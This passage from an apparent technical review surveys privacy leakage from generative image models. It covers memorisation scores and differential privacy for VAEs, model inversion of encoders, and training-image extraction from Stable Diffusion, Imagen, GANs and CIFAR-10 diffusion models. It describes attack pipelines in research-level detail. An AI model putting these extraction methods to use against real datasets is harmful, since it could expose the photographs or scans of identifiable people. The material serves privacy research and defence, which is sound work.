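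The β-VAE minimises $D+\beta R$. Raising β makes reconstructions worse and codes less informative, but β alone is not enough to predict a model's rate and distortion. Alemi and colleagues generated artificial data that carried 0.5 nats of information about a hidden binary variable. An ordinary VAE, with β equal to 1, learned to generate the data perfectly while its codes had a rate of only 0.0002 nats, because its decoder was flexible enough to model the data without using the code. When they trained the same network to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it generated the data just as well and reached a rate of 0.4999 nats.

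The scale of β is also partly arbitrary. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) notes that for a decoder with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the distortion is the squared error multiplied by $1/(2s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation the designer assumes for each pixel. Halving $s$ multiplies the distortion by four, which has the same effect on training as dividing β by four. An owner describing how much the codes could leak should therefore report the average penalty in bits, not β.

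Direct tests of β against leakage from a VAE are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The closest experiment is in *Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021), which trained encoders with a KL penalty on CelebA faces and on handwritten digits randomly coloured red, green or blue. Each encoder served one task, such as recognising the digit. An attacker who knew the encoder and had some labelled examples then trained a network to infer something else from the codes, such as the colour. Raising β or shortening the codes reduced what the attacker could infer. On the coloured digits, the encoder could keep its accuracy on the intended task while the leakage fell.

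This is encouraging, but it probably overstates what β would do in a VAE. The decoders in these experiments output a label rather than an image, so the networks can discard a digit's colour without losing accuracy, whereas a VAE needs the colour to reconstruct the digit. A heavier penalty in a VAE removes whatever contributes least to reconstruction, which is not necessarily the most private information. A small scar changes few pixels and may vanish early, but the shape of a face would be among the last features removed.

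Alsulaimawi and Liu avoid this problem by specifying the private attribute in advance. During training, a second network learns to infer that attribute from the codes, and the encoder learns to make it fail. In tests on digits, faces and motion-sensor data, an attacker's AUC fell close to that of guessing, while performance on the intended task stayed within about one percentage point of an autoencoder trained without the protection. Their loss also includes a KL penalty, weighted by λ (their β controls usefulness), but the results do not show how much of the protection comes from it.

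### Rebuilding a record from its code

The information ceiling limits every possible attacker. Actual attacks show how much a capable one gets from codes that no KL penalty restrains.

*An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Segmentation Techniques* (Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on U-Net and SegNet, two networks that label the parts of a brain scan. Both compress the scan into a code and then expand the code into a map of brain regions. Neither network reconstructs the scan, so the attacker has to build a decoder that does. The attacker runs other people's scans through the encoder and trains this inversion decoder to turn each resulting code back into its scan.

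The researchers had 40 MRI scans. In each of four rounds, they trained the labelling network on ten scans and the inversion decoder on the other 30, then gave the decoder the codes of the first ten. The reconstructions were blurry. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.73 for U-Net and 0.61 for SegNet on scans with the skull removed, and 0.50 and 0.43 on scans with the skull left in.

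Blurry scans can still identify people. Subbanna and colleagues ranked the original scans by their similarity to each reconstruction. The correct original ranked first for 30 of the 40 U-Net reconstructions and 26 of the 40 SegNet reconstructions. When they measured similarity by a simple correlation of brightness, it ranked first for only 16 and 14, respectively.

They describe this as recovering training data, and the ten scans were training data for the labelling network, but the attacker already had the codes of those scans. They write that a real attacker would first have to obtain the codes, perhaps by looking for ones on which the network is unusually confident, but they did not try this. They also did not run the attack on scans that neither network had trained on. It would probably have recovered those equally well, which would mean that the codes contained enough information to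 reconstruct the scans and the network need not have memorised anything.

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, consider a setting in which codes leak by design. In split inference, a phone runs the first layers of a large network and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. The server therefore receives an intermediate representation $h^*$ instead of the photograph. It also knows the phone's part of the network, $f$, because many services use the same public image encoders. The attacker looks for a picture $x$ that minimises

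$$d(f(x),h^*)+\lambda R(x),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations and $R$ penalises unnatural pictures.

The attack uses Stable Diffusion for $R$. Generation starts from noise. At each step the attacker estimates what the finished picture will look like, runs that estimate through $f$, compares the output with $h^*$, and adjusts the picture to reduce the difference. The final picture has to look natural and also produce the intercepted representation.

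Lei and colleagues tested several image encoders on 30 pictures, ten from each of three datasets. The table shows structural similarity scores for one version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with text, as the phone runs more of the network.

| Last layer run on the phone | DRAG | Best of three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
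| 9 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Early layers give the picture away to almost any method. DRAG's advantage is at the deep layers, which owners might have hoped were safe.

Some of the detail in the deep-layer pictures must come from Stable Diffusion, though. When the researchers replaced it with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms and kept the representation the same, the score at layer 12 dropped from 0.67 to 0.40, about the same as the best earlier attack. An attacker with a good model of natural pictures can fill in what the code leaves out, so a convincing detail in a recovered face may be invented.

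Two existing defences were only partly successful at layer 12. NoPeek, which trains the phone's layers to reveal less about the input, lowered the score to 0.45 at its strongest setting. DISCO, which blanks out parts of the representation, lowered it to 0.08, but the blanked parts had unusually small values, and the score rose to 0.46 once the attacker ignored parts with small values. Shuffling the pieces of the representation damaged the reconstructions more, but some still kept key features of the original.

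Neither of these attacks targets a VAE, and none of the target networks has a KL penalty that adds noise to its codes. DRAG targets pictures that someone submits to the network in use, rather than training data, and the 30 test pictures came from validation sets.

### What the weights retain

An owner who releases only the decoder of a VAE exposes no codes of real records. The risk is then that the decoder has memorised some of them. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, propose a score for this. For record $x_i$ in a training set $\mathcal{D}$, it is

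$$M_i=\log P(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D})-\log P(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\}).$$

$P(x_i|\mathcal{D})$ is the probability density that models trained on $\mathcal{D}$ assign to the record $x_i$, averaged over many training runs. The second term is the same quantity for models trained without $x_i$. A score of 0 means that including the record made no difference to its density, and a score of 10 means that including it multiplied the density by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

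Training a separate VAE without each record would take far too long, so the researchers split the training set into ten parts and trained ten VAEs, leaving a different part out of each. They did this ten times with different splits, so every record was in the training data of 90 models and absent from that of the other ten.

| VAE trained on | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, slower training | 3.5 | about 80 |
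| Handwritten digits, faster training | 4.4 | about 210 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97 | about 900 |
| CelebA faces | about 60 | about 6,500 |

The scores are not comparable between datasets, because densities depend on the type of picture. Within each dataset, a few records score far above the rest. Some of these pictures look odd, but others look much like pictures with low scores.

One image of a digit from the slower training run shows what a high score means. Models trained without the image gave it a log-density of about −178, which made it an extreme outlier. Including it in training raised that to about −97, roughly the average for that digit. The same happened with faces, where more than half of the 5% with the highest scores had densities within the range of the middle 90% of all faces.

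Standard checks for overfitting did not detect this. With slower training, the VAE's error was no higher on new digits than on training digits, yet the highest score was still about 80. With faster training, high scores appeared before any gap between the two errors, so stopping early would not have prevented them entirely. Carlini and colleagues had seen the same in GPT-2, which had memorised passages despite a small average gap.

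### Why nearest-neighbour checks can miss it

Many papers on generative models print a few samples next to the closest training pictures to show that the model does not copy. Van den Burg and Williams compared their memorisation score with a more careful version of this check. For each training picture, they divided the distance to the nearest held-out picture by the distance to the nearest generated one. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. They found no strong relation between the ratio and the score for either faces or digits.

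Part of the reason is the distance measure, since shifting a picture by a few pixels can put it far from the original. Another is that samples reveal only what a model produces often. Suppose the chance of generating a near-copy of some photograph is $10^{-40}$ if the photograph was not in the training set and $10^{-5}$ if it was. The score is then about 81, as for the digit above, but 10,000 samples would contain only 0.1 near-copies on average, so the check would usually find nothing.

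The same example shows that a high score does not guarantee a successful extraction. An attacker with only 10,000 samples would usually find nothing either, though one with the weights or millions of samples might succeed.

The score can miss memorization of duplicated records. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing one leaves the other, and the model may learn it almost as well as before. The score is then low even if the model frequently reproduces the photograph. Repetition made GPT-2 much more likely to reproduce a passage, so a low score is least reassuring for the records that are easiest to extract. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately set duplicates aside, though they noticed repeated CIFAR-10 training pictures of cars among the samples printed in two papers on other generative models.

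### Why the penalty does not limit the score

All the VAEs in these experiments had the standard KL penalty, as did those that Hilprecht and colleagues attacked successfully. A constructed example shows why the penalty did not stop them from memorising.

The latent space can be divided into 280 regions of equal probability under $p(z)$, one for each of the 280 face photographs. The encoder assigns each photograph a random code from its region, and the decoder returns that photograph for any code in the region. The KL penalty for each photograph is $\log 280$, which is 5.6 nats or 8.1 bits, about the same as the penalty for seven coordinates in the earlier example with 32. The pooled codes follow $p(z)$ exactly, yet decoding a random code from $p(z)$ always returns a training photograph.

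The memorisation score in this example can be as high as one likes. Suppose the decoder's assumed standard deviation is $s=0.01$ for each pixel, and the most similar other photograph differs by 0.1 in each pixel. If the training set lacks $x_i$, the best match is that other photograph, and each pixel lowers the log-density by $0.1^2/(2\times0.01^2)=50$ nats. Over 10,000 pixels the score is about 500,000. Making $s$ smaller raises the score further, while the KL penalty remains at 5.6 nats. (A real encoder uses bell curves and not neat regions, so its penalty would be somewhat higher.)

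The KL penalty penalizes information in the latent code but not information stored in the decoder's weights. When the decoder has memorized a training photograph, the code only has to identify which photograph to reproduce.

A very large β could still reduce memorisation indirectly. If it forces the KL penalty to zero, a decoder that returns one picture per code can do no better than the average of all 280 photographs, and removing one photograph hardly changes that average. The owner's model would then produce only a single blurred face. This protection depends on a simple decoder. The more flexible decoder that did not use the code in Alemi and colleagues' experiment can learn its training data at a rate of zero, so it could memorise every record while the KL penalty stayed at zero.

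### Differential privacy does limit it

Differential privacy is a property of the whole training procedure. Let $A(\mathcal{D})$ be the model that a randomised procedure $A$ produces from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$ that differ in one record and any set $W$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(\mathcal{D}_1)\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(\mathcal{D}_2)\in W].$$

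With ε = 0.1, including a record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7 times, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times.

A limit on the memorisation score follows in a few steps. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the full training set and $\mathcal{D}_2$ the same set without $x_i$. Training a model and then drawing one sample from it is also a randomised procedure, and the sampling step never looks at the training data, so it cannot weaken the guarantee. The inequality therefore holds for samples as well as for models. Now let $W$ be a small ball of pictures around $x_i$. The chance that a sample lands in the ball is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times higher with $x_i$ in the training set than without it. Dividing both sides by the volume of the ball and letting the ball shrink to a point gives

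$$P(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(x_i\,|\,\mathcal{D}\setminus\{x_i\}),$$

and taking logarithms gives $M_i\le\varepsilon$. The limit holds for every record, however unusual, and for any type of decoder. Van den Burg and Williams add that the reverse does not hold. A model whose highest score is ε need not come from an ε-differentially private procedure.

In practice, most private training meets only a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

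$$\Pr[A(\mathcal{D}_1)\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(\mathcal{D}_2)\in W]+\delta.$$

The last step of the derivation then fails. Dividing δ by the volume of a shrinking ball gives a number that grows without limit, so the memorisation score has no bound. The chance of a near-copy is still bounded. For example, if ε = 1, δ = 0.001, and a sample would land near $x_i$ with probability $10^{-6}$ when the record is left out of training, the probability when it is included is at most about 0.001. Almost all of that bound comes from δ, so δ should be much smaller than the chance of a copy the owner will accept.

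### What privacy costs a VAE

Bernau, Robl and Kerschbaum (2022) tested this in *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference*. They trained VAEs on photographs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, using either 1,906 photographs of 20 public figures or 2,773 photographs of 50, with half of each set used for training. To make training private, they limited the size of each gradient so that no record could have too much influence on an update, then added random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε. They set δ to one divided by the number of records.

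They attacked each VAE with Hilprecht and colleagues' reconstruction attack, a form of membership inference. They scored the attack by average precision, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. To measure quality, they trained a classifier on faces from the VAE and tested how often it recognised people in real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs was right 78% of the time with 20 people and 66% with 50.

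Without added noise, the attack was perfect. Adding enough noise to lower the attack's average precision to 0.75 (ε of about 100 million) reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52%. Adding enough to lower the attack's average precision to 0.6 (ε of about 100,000) reduced the classifier's accuracy to 31%.

Those values guarantee nothing, since a factor of $e^{100{,}000}$ permits any amount of memorisation. The noise still weakened the attack. Bernau and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the noise kept the VAE from fitting its training photographs much better than new ones. This helps against this attack, but a better one might still succeed.

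Adding more noise, to lower ε to about 350, made the VAE encoder's codes so noisy that the decoder learned to ignore them, and the classifier did no better than always predicting the most common person. Even this ε is too large to rule out a memorisation score of 80, like the digit's. A serious guarantee would need an ε of perhaps 1 to 10.

Results on a second dataset, recordings from phone motion sensors, looked better but are less informative. A VAE with ε of about 16 could still produce data that distinguished sitting from standing, though not the various kinds of movement. However, the attack had an average precision of only 0.52 before any noise was added, so there was almost no leakage to prevent. The researchers suggest that the VAE learned general trends because the dataset had more recordings and sensor data is ambiguous.

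Bernau and colleagues also tested a method that gives a VAE's noisy codes a formal privacy guarantee. It confines each coordinate of a record's mean to the range from −3 to 3 and sets a minimum standard deviation σ for the noise. These limits hold for every record, whereas the KL penalty only encourages them on average. With 32 coordinates, two records' means can be at most $6\sqrt{32}\approx34$ apart. By the formula they use, an ε of 1 with δ = 0.001 then requires a σ of about 128, some 250 times the standard deviation of 0.5 in the earlier example. With that much noise added to means between −3 and 3, a code carries almost no information about its record.

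They used such VAEs to disguise the photographs before training another VAE on them. Of the methods they tried, this gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy on faces. The classifier's accuracy even rose as the noise increased. They attribute this to the disguised pictures becoming simpler, with only the essential features of a face on a grey background. The accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how realistic the pictures were. Across all their experiments, they rarely found a setting where the relative gain in privacy exceeded the relative loss in accuracy.

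## Training images extracted from diffusion models in 2023

A VAE can memorise photographs that rarely appear in its samples, so a high memorisation score does not mean that anyone can extract them. Some training images can be extracted from diffusion models, however. In January 2023 Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the GPT-2 attack, reported in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that they had recovered near-exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and from Imagen, a text-to-image model that Google had kept private.

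### From 350,000 captions to 94 images

The main target was version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million captioned images. The attacker can submit any prompt and knows the captions of some training images, but cannot choose or see the random noise that generation starts from.

GPT-2 had been far more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in its training data, so the researchers looked for repeated images first. Because comparing every pair of images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, they used CLIP to reduce each image to 512 numbers, and treated two images as near-duplicates if their lists of numbers had a high cosine similarity. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated images, 175 million in all.

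The next step picks out likely copies without looking at the training set. Runs with the same prompt start from different noise and normally produce different images, so if many runs produce almost the same image, the model has probably memorised it. For each caption, the researchers searched the 500 images for a group of at least ten in which every image nearly matched every other. Searching for pairs gave more false positives. Ordinary pixel distance was misleading because two images with large grey backgrounds are close even when their subjects differ. The researchers therefore cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the corresponding tiles that matched worst.

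Finally, they ranked the groups by how alike their members were and compared the images with the training set, using the distance

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a picture and each value lies between 0 and 1. An image counted as extracted if it was within 0.15 of a training image. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file moves it by about 0.02. The examples that the researchers print are all within 0.05 of the original.

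They extracted 94 images by this test. They also judged the 1,000 top-ranked images by eye and counted 109 near-copies in total, although they give the number of additional images as 13, which would make 107. The strict test succeeded for about one in 3,700 captions, and judging by eye for about one in 3,200.

Neither figure is an estimate of how much of Stable Diffusion's training set the model can reproduce. The researchers tried only the most-duplicated images, so the share they extracted overstates the share for ordinary images. But their filter also misses any image that appears in fewer than ten of the 500 samples.

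The attack could identify 50 memorised images with no false positives. If an attacker wanted all the memorised images the attack found, more than half of the flagged images would still have been memorised.

Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the extracted images. For instance, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced an image at a distance of 0.031 from a portrait of her in the training set. A request for a photograph of Barack Obama produced an obvious likeness, but it was more than 0.3 away from every training image, so the researchers did not count it. All the extracted images were already public. The same attack on a model trained on medical scans would presumably recover scans from its training set.

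This attack meets Sun and colleagues' definition of model inversion, with the captions as the prior information. It required captions, but Sharma and Martiniani have since extracted images from the same version of Stable Diffusion without them (*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, 2026).

Imagen, which has 2 billion parameters, leaked training images at about 85 times the rate of Stable Diffusion. The researchers prompted it with the captions of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images and recovered 23 of the images, or 2.3%. Part of the gap must come from testing only the top 1,000 images, compared with the top 350,000 for Stable Diffusion.

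### 1,280 small pictures from CIFAR-10

Training a large text-to-image model costs millions of dollars, so the researchers used small models for controlled tests. They trained 16 diffusion models without labels or captions, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They generated 65,536 images from each model, about a million in total, and compared every one with the training set.

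A fixed distance threshold failed. At 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to many training pictures at once. The researchers needed to know whether a generated picture $\hat x$ was *unusually* close to one training picture $x$, so they divided by the average distance to the 50 nearest training pictures, the set $S$:

$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{0.5\times\operatorname{mean}_{y\in S}\,\ell_2(\hat x,y)}.$$

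Suppose a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest training picture and an average of 0.07 from its nearest 50. Its score is 1.7. A generated car that is 0.07 from its nearest training picture and an average of 0.20 from its nearest 50 scores 0.7. The car is the better candidate even though it is farther from its nearest training picture.

The search found 1,280 different training pictures, about 2.5% of the dataset. An outsider could not have run it, because it requires the training set. The researchers describe it as a check of what the models had memorised, not as an attack.

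Another attack assumes that the attacker already has half of the picture. The attacker hides the left half, has the model fill it in 5,000 times, and keeps the ten results on which the target model's loss is lowest relative to that of a second model that was not trained on the picture. Over 100 pictures, the results were much closer to the original when the target model had trained on the picture than when it had not. This comparison separates memorisation from skilful guessing. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the only way to tell them apart was by how closely the images matched.

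### GANs copied too, but less

The test of GANs may be the most relevant part of the 2023 work, because Sun and colleagues' survey was about GANs and VAEs. Carlini and colleagues took five GANs and two diffusion models that other researchers had trained on all of CIFAR-10, generated about a million pictures from each, and repeated the search. A lower FID means better pictures.

| Model | Type | FID | Training pictures found |
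|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |

Every GAN reproduced some training pictures, although a GAN's generator never receives one as input. At the same FID, the diffusion model reproduced twice as many as the best GAN. The researchers conclude that better models memorise more, which fits the models at the top and bottom of the table. The trend is weak among the GANs, since E2GAN reproduced more training pictures than DiffBigGAN but generated much worse ones.

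These results are strong evidence that image GANs output training images, but weaker evidence that an attacker can collect them. In a million samples from StyleGAN-ADA, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of new pictures would return about 10,000 false positives along with the 150 real copies. An attacker also can't generate 500 images from one caption, because these GANs don't take captions. The researchers did not test VAEs.

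Some pictures seem to be easy for any model to memorise. A StyleGAN that the researchers trained reproduced 361 training pictures, and 244 of those were among the 1,280 extracted from the diffusion models. If each model had memorised pictures at random, the overlap would have been about ten.

### The perfect denoiser returns training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and it is easy to work out what the best possible denoiser would do. Given a noisy picture $x$, it cannot know which training picture lies underneath. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the training pictures, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced $x$. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, derive this for training pictures $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

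$$D(x;\sigma)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose a picture is a single number and the training set consists of 0 and 1. The denoiser receives the input 0.1.

For an input of 0.1 at noise 0.1, the training point 0 has weight $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ and the training point 1 has weight $e^{-40.5}\approx3\times10^{-18}$, so the output is almost exactly 0. At noise 1, the weights are $e^{-0.005}\approx0.995$ and $e^{-0.405}\approx0.667$, so the output is $0.667/1.662\approx0.40$. With that much noise, an input of 0.1 could easily have started as a 1.

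Generation begins at a high noise level, where the output is close to the average of the whole training set. As the noise falls, the nearest training point gains weight until it outweighs all the others. The process therefore ends at 0 or 1, and with the 280 face photographs it would end at one of those photographs. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes each training point as pulling the noisy picture towards itself, and attributes anything new that a diffusion model makes to imperfect optimisation of its objective.

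The same is true of a GAN's objective when one takes it literally, but a GAN has to find its way there through a discriminator. A diffusion model trains on the pictures directly. (In Stable Diffusion, the $y_i$ are latent codes of pictures, so the autoencoder also affects what leaks.)

The formula also accounts for the membership attack of Rao and colleagues, which measures how much noise a model predicts in a clean picture. The model predicts little noise in a training picture because the weighted average is almost identical to the picture itself. It predicts more in a new picture, which lies some distance from the average.

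### Why most samples are not copies

If the training objective rewards copying, it is unclear why good diffusion models mostly produce new images. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats this as the central problem for any theory of the subject.

Suppose real records are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the training set contains only 0 and 1. For an input of 0.1 at noise 0.1, the ideal denoiser for the real distribution returns about 0.13, while the ideal denoiser for the training set returns 0. At the same noise level, the second denoiser's output also jumps from 0.007 for an input of 0.45 to 0.993 for an input of 0.55. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and such abrupt ones much later, so a network may behave more like the first denoiser for a long stage of training.

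Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long this stage lasts. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grey. They counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training face was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Two times stood out:

- $\tau_{\text{gen}}$, when the samples become good, was about 100,000 training steps whatever the number of faces.
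- $\tau_{\text{mem}}$, when copies begin to appear, was about $300n$ steps for $n$ faces.

A model trained on 1,000 faces makes good new faces from step 100,000 and starts to copy its training images at around step 300,000. With 10,000 faces, copying starts at around 3 million steps, so an owner who stops training before then can get a good model without detectable copies. At this rate, a model trained on about 330 faces would start to copy just as its samples became good. A model trained on the 280 photographs of the running example would start to copy before that point, so stopping early would not give the owner good samples without copying.

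Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to $n$, even when every model had seen each of its faces equally often after the same number of steps. A model usually sees each face less often when the training set is larger, so they removed this difference by using the whole set in every step. They attribute the delay to the shape of the objective, which changes with $n$.

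Larger networks reach both times sooner. If the number of training pictures exceeds a limit that depends on the network, the network lacks the capacity to memorise them, however long it trains. The factor of 300 will not carry over to Stable Diffusion, which is far larger than these networks of 1 to 16 million parameters. These networks were also trained with plain gradient descent. In tests on artificial data, both times came much earlier with Adam, the method most developers use.

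Other experiments show the same dependence on training time and training set size. A membership attack on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models identified 5% of the training images at a 1% false-positive rate after training had processed 5 million images, and 99% after 102 million. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports no copies among 10,000 samples from a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. When a model was trained on 1,000 images for ten times as long as usual, over 90% of its samples were copies.

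Gu and colleagues found no copies, but this does not contradict the hundreds found in samples from models trained on the same dataset. If a million samples contain 300 copies, 10,000 samples contain about three. Their test for copying, which Bonnaire and colleagues also used, also misses perfect copies of any picture that occurs twice in the training set. Such a copy is equally close to both occurrences, so its nearest neighbour is no closer than its second nearest and the test does not count it.

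### Do only duplicated images leak?

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training set. In the formula for the optimal denoiser, a picture with 100 copies has 100 times the weight of a picture that appears once. For an input of 0.1 at noise 1, the output is 0.40 if the training set contains one 0 and one 1, and rises to 0.99 if it contains one 0 and a hundred 1s.

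Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, a month before the extraction work. They generated 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion with captions from its training data and looked for matches among 12 million training images. They measured similarity with a network built to detect copies, and 1.88% of the generated images scored above 0.5. The training images they matched had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image.

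Their 1.88% is much higher than one caption in 3,700 mainly because they count a generated image if it repeats one object or background, such as a sofa that appeared in about 20% of images when the prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print". Such an image is only a partial copy, not an extracted record in the strict sense.

Carlini and colleagues had chosen to look for duplicated images, so their list could hardly have contained many others. They ran a separate search for unusual images, whose CLIP embeddings were furthest from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which occurred only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 tested. The three images show that a picture can leak without being duplicated. They also suggest that people who look least like everyone else in the data may be most at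 risk.

Diffusion models trained on small datasets can copy images that aren't duplicated. Somepalli and colleagues trained one model on 300 CelebA faces and another on 3,000. Both produced blatant copies, though the second did so only occasionally. With the full dataset, they found near matches but no exact ones. They also point out that duplicating every image 1,000 times would change nothing if the number of training steps stayed the same, because the effect of duplication depends on how often an image occurs compared with the others.

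Removing duplicates from the training data reduces extraction, but the size of the reduction depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained on the remaining images. The number of training images they could extract from the samples fell from 1,280 to 986, a drop of only 23%. They expect a larger benefit for models like Stable Diffusion, where extraction was more strongly correlated with duplication.

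OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes changes to the training data of its image generator. Before making these changes, OpenAI had also noticed that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images verbatim. It sampled images for 50,000 training prompts to find out which images were being reproduced.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is the best large-scale test of whether removing duplicates prevents copying, because its developers removed them before training. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, tested versions 1.4 and 2.1 on about 50 images that each occurred at least 250 times in part of the original data. Version 1.4 copied some of them, and version 2.1 copied almost none. But when they gave version 2.1 100,000 randomly chosen user prompts, about 1,200 of the generated images had a similarity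 score above 0.5 with a training image. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data, so it will have missed other copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also reports largely intact training images from systems trained on deduplicated data.

Differential privacy would in principle protect images that occur only once. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on their CIFAR-10 models, training failed every time, even with ε around 50, which guarantees little privacy.

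### Captions as keys

Duplicate training images explain only some of the copying, and Somepalli and colleagues traced much of the rest to captions. Among heavily duplicated images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied only those whose duplicates also had similar captions.

The ideal denoiser suggests a reason. When a model accepts prompts, the weighted average for a prompt includes only the training images with that caption. If only one image has it, the average is that image at every noise level, however large the rest of the training set is. A real network shares what it learns between captions, so it doesn't fully match this ideal, but a distinctive caption still pushes its output towards the image it came with. In an extreme case, Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The labels contained no information about the content, yet the share of copies among the model's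 samples rose from zero to more than 65%.

To test how captions affect copying, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of the generated images' similarity scores. On photographs of ten kinds of object, copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Copying with captions of six random tokens fell in between, so a caption is better at retrieving its training image when it relates to what the image shows.

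They then made some images five times as likely to come up in training. Copying increased when each repeated image kept one caption. There was less copying when a captioning program supplied 20 different captions for each image, and on one dataset copying then decreased as the images became more frequent. The ideal denoiser would copy in both cases, so the difference must arise during training, probably because the network is trained on each pairing of caption and image less often when the captions vary.

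Varying the captions is therefore an easy defence. On 10,000 web images without added duplicates, training with 20 captions per image lowered the copying score from 0.638 to 0.420. When both images and captions were duplicated, the score fell from 0.663 to 0.470. Inserting random words into a user's prompt after training was less effective, lowering the 0.638 score to 0.524, and an attacker with the model's weights can skip that step.

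Names are a particular problem for the people in the photographs because a name is distinctive, it describes the picture, and an attacker looking for someone usually knows it. The full caption of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", but her name alone was enough to retrieve it.

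## Extraction from diffusion models without captions

In Carlini and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion, prompting with a training image's caption made the model much more likely to reproduce that image and gave the attacker a group of samples to compare. Suppose a model copies a photograph in 20% of runs with its caption, but only once in 100,000 runs without it. In 500 runs with the caption, the model would produce about 100 copies, which a filter for near-identical images could easily find. In 500 runs without it, there would be only a 0.5% chance of getting a copy, and the filter could not distinguish a single copy from the other images.

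Many diffusion models accept no prompt. Carlini and colleagues found copies of training images in such models' output only by searching the training set. These models also seem to copy less, judging by Gu and colleagues' test with random labels. Without captions, an attacker needs other ways to steer the model towards memorised images and to recognise them.

### Steering with a classifier

Classifier guidance, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes, steers a diffusion model that has no prompt. By Bayes' rule, for a noisy picture $x_t$ and a label $c$,

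$$\nabla\log p(x_t\,|\,c)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(c\,|\,x_t).$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change to the pixels that raises a quantity fastest. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, since removing the noise it predicts makes the picture more plausible. A separate classifier, trained on noisy pictures, supplies the second term. The user can multiply this term by a weight $\lambda$ to strengthen or weaken the classifier's influence.

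In the earlier example, where a picture is a single number and the training set consists of 0 and 1, the ideal denoiser turned an input of 0.1 at noise 1 into 0.40. If the user asks for a 0 and has the best possible classifier, guidance with λ = 1 lowers this output by 0.40, to 0. With λ = 2, the output is −0.40, which is not close to either training picture. Strong guidance can push the output past the training data.

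### Clusters as substitute labels

*SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) creates labels from the model's own samples. The attacker has the model's weights but none of its training data. The attacker generates many images, computes features for each with SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, and sorts the images into 100 clusters. After dropping clusters whose members differ too much, the attacker adds noise to the remaining images and trains a classifier to recognise their clusters. This classifier then steers each new image towards a randomly chosen cluster.

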